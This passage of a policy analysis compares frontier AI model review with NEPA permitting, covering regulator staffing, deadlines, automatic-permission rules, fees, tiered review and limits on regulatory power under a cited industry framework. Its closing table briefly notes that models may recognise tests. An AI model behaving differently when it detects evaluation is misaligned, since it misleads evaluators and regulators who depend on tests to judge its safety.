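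Suppose five developers each release a model every 84 days, or about 22 models a year in total. A regulator has three teams that each take 60 days to review a model, so it can review about 18 a year. If missing a deadline means automatic permission, about four models a year would be released without a completed review. If release stays prohibited until the review is complete, four models would be waiting by the end of the first year. The teams together finish one review every 20 days, so the next developer to apply would wait about 80 days for its review to start, and the queue would keep growing. A fourth team would solve the problem under either rule.

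Legislators can set different defaults for different models when the regulator misses its deadline. A routine update could go ahead automatically, much as a factory with an expired pollution permit can usually keep operating if it applied for renewal on time. A new model that had crossed a danger threshold in the developer's own tests could stay off the market until the regulator finished its review. The regulator might get one 30-day extension if it gave its reasons in writing.

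Either side could abuse a deadline. If permission is automatic once the deadline passes, a developer might submit incomplete information and hope that time runs out. A regulator could respond as Kelsey did and keep declaring the file incomplete, even when it has everything it needs. The law should therefore list what a developer has to submit, and start the clock when evaluators have all of it.

### Enough people to do the work

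Lack of resources is probably the biggest cause of delay under NEPA, according to Legal Planet. A deadline doesn't give agencies more staff, and the new permitting law doesn't allow shortages as an excuse, which could push agencies to cut corners.

CAISI would have a different mix of costs. Khan says that an earlier draft of the House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year. Computing power would be a fairly small problem, because testing a model takes far less of it than training one. It would be harder to pay experts enough to turn down jobs at AI companies and to build secure computer systems for classified tests. CAISI would also need rules on conflicts of interest, because most people with the right experience have worked for the companies they would be judging.

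Khan questions whether the government needs a new industry of private evaluators. Because there are only about five frontier developers, public employees could do the evaluations, perhaps sooner than a new industry could. Developers could pay for the work through fees, as drug companies do. If five developers split $100 million in fees equally, each would pay $20 million. The regulator would then depend on the industry for its budget, but no company could take its fee to a more lenient evaluator.

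Regulators can also save time by reusing earlier work. Under NEPA, an agency can study a whole programme first, then write a shorter "tiered" study for each project. Zapatka and Landau found that tiered impact statements for low-carbon energy took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 for standard ones. The sample was small, and the 593 days leave out the time spent on the programme study. An AI regulator could similarly test a family of models in depth once, then check what changed in each version, provided it also looked for changes the developer hadn't mentioned.

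### Limits on the regulator's power

More staff and a power to block models would also make it easier for a regulator to do too much. Anthropic's June 2026 framework offers several safeguards against this, which legislators could combine as they like. One would let the government act only if it found one of four violations:

1. The developer hasn't completed or published the required safety reports or independent evaluation.
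2. The evaluator wasn't qualified or independent enough.
3. The evaluator didn't have enough time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The government could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on a model already in use. It couldn't act on its own assessment of the risk.

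This list would stop officials from delaying a model to study another subject. The third violation is the most likely to become open-ended, since an official could always say the evaluator needed another week. Congress could prevent that by specifying how many days and what kinds of access an evaluator must have.

The ban on using the government's own assessment is riskier. If the NSA found a dangerous ability in classified tests but the developer's evaluator missed it, officials might have no grounds to act. The ban also fits badly with the framework's suggestion that a government agency could eventually take over the independent evaluations, because the agency's own assessment would then be the evidence the government needed to act.

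A second safeguard in Anthropic's proposal would require the government to sue before it could impose any remedy, so a slow case would usually leave the model on the market. Under NEPA, an opponent sues to overturn a permit, and any delay hurts the developer. For imminent catastrophic risks, Anthropic suggests faster lawsuits, or temporary restrictions that end after a set period unless a court upholds them.

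The third safeguard is equal treatment, backed by expedited judicial review. The government would have to hold models with equivalent abilities to the same standard, and a developer could quickly go to court if it didn't. This would have given Anthropic and OpenAI a way to contest the restrictions of June 2026, when officials published no standard. The safeguard would work only if judges had a clear standard to apply, because under a vague one the parties could still argue at length about what "significant risk" means.

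The table sets each feature against the NEPA problem it would address.

| Feature | NEPA problem it addresses | Evidence | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical standard | A study has no stopping point | Pollution limits give a clear result; AI tests can measure some abilities and safeguards | Models may recognise tests; the standard may take years to write |
| Deadline alone | Reviews can go on indefinitely | Weak: 41% of impact statements took two years or less in both 2022 and 2024 | Agencies extend deadlines or rush |
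| Deadline with money for staff | Agencies lack people | Median drug approval time fell from 27 to 14 months | Last-minute approvals may be less safe |
| Page limit | Defensive documents grow | Median energy statement fell from 260 to 212 pages | Agencies can move material into appendices |
| Automatic permission | A slow regulator blocks the applicant | Early US drug and chemical laws used it; nobody has tested it on frontier models | Models escape review when the regulator is busiest |
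| Continued prohibition with one limited extension | The applicant has no date for a decision | Untested for AI | A backlog keeps safe models off the market |
| Listed violations only | Officials can always ask for more | Untested for AI | The regulator can't act on a danger outside the list |
| Government must go to court | An official's delay is enough to stop a project | Untested for AI | A dangerous model stays on sale during the case |
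| Expedited judicial review | Lawsuits last for years | Untested for AI | Judges have little time to understand technical evidence |
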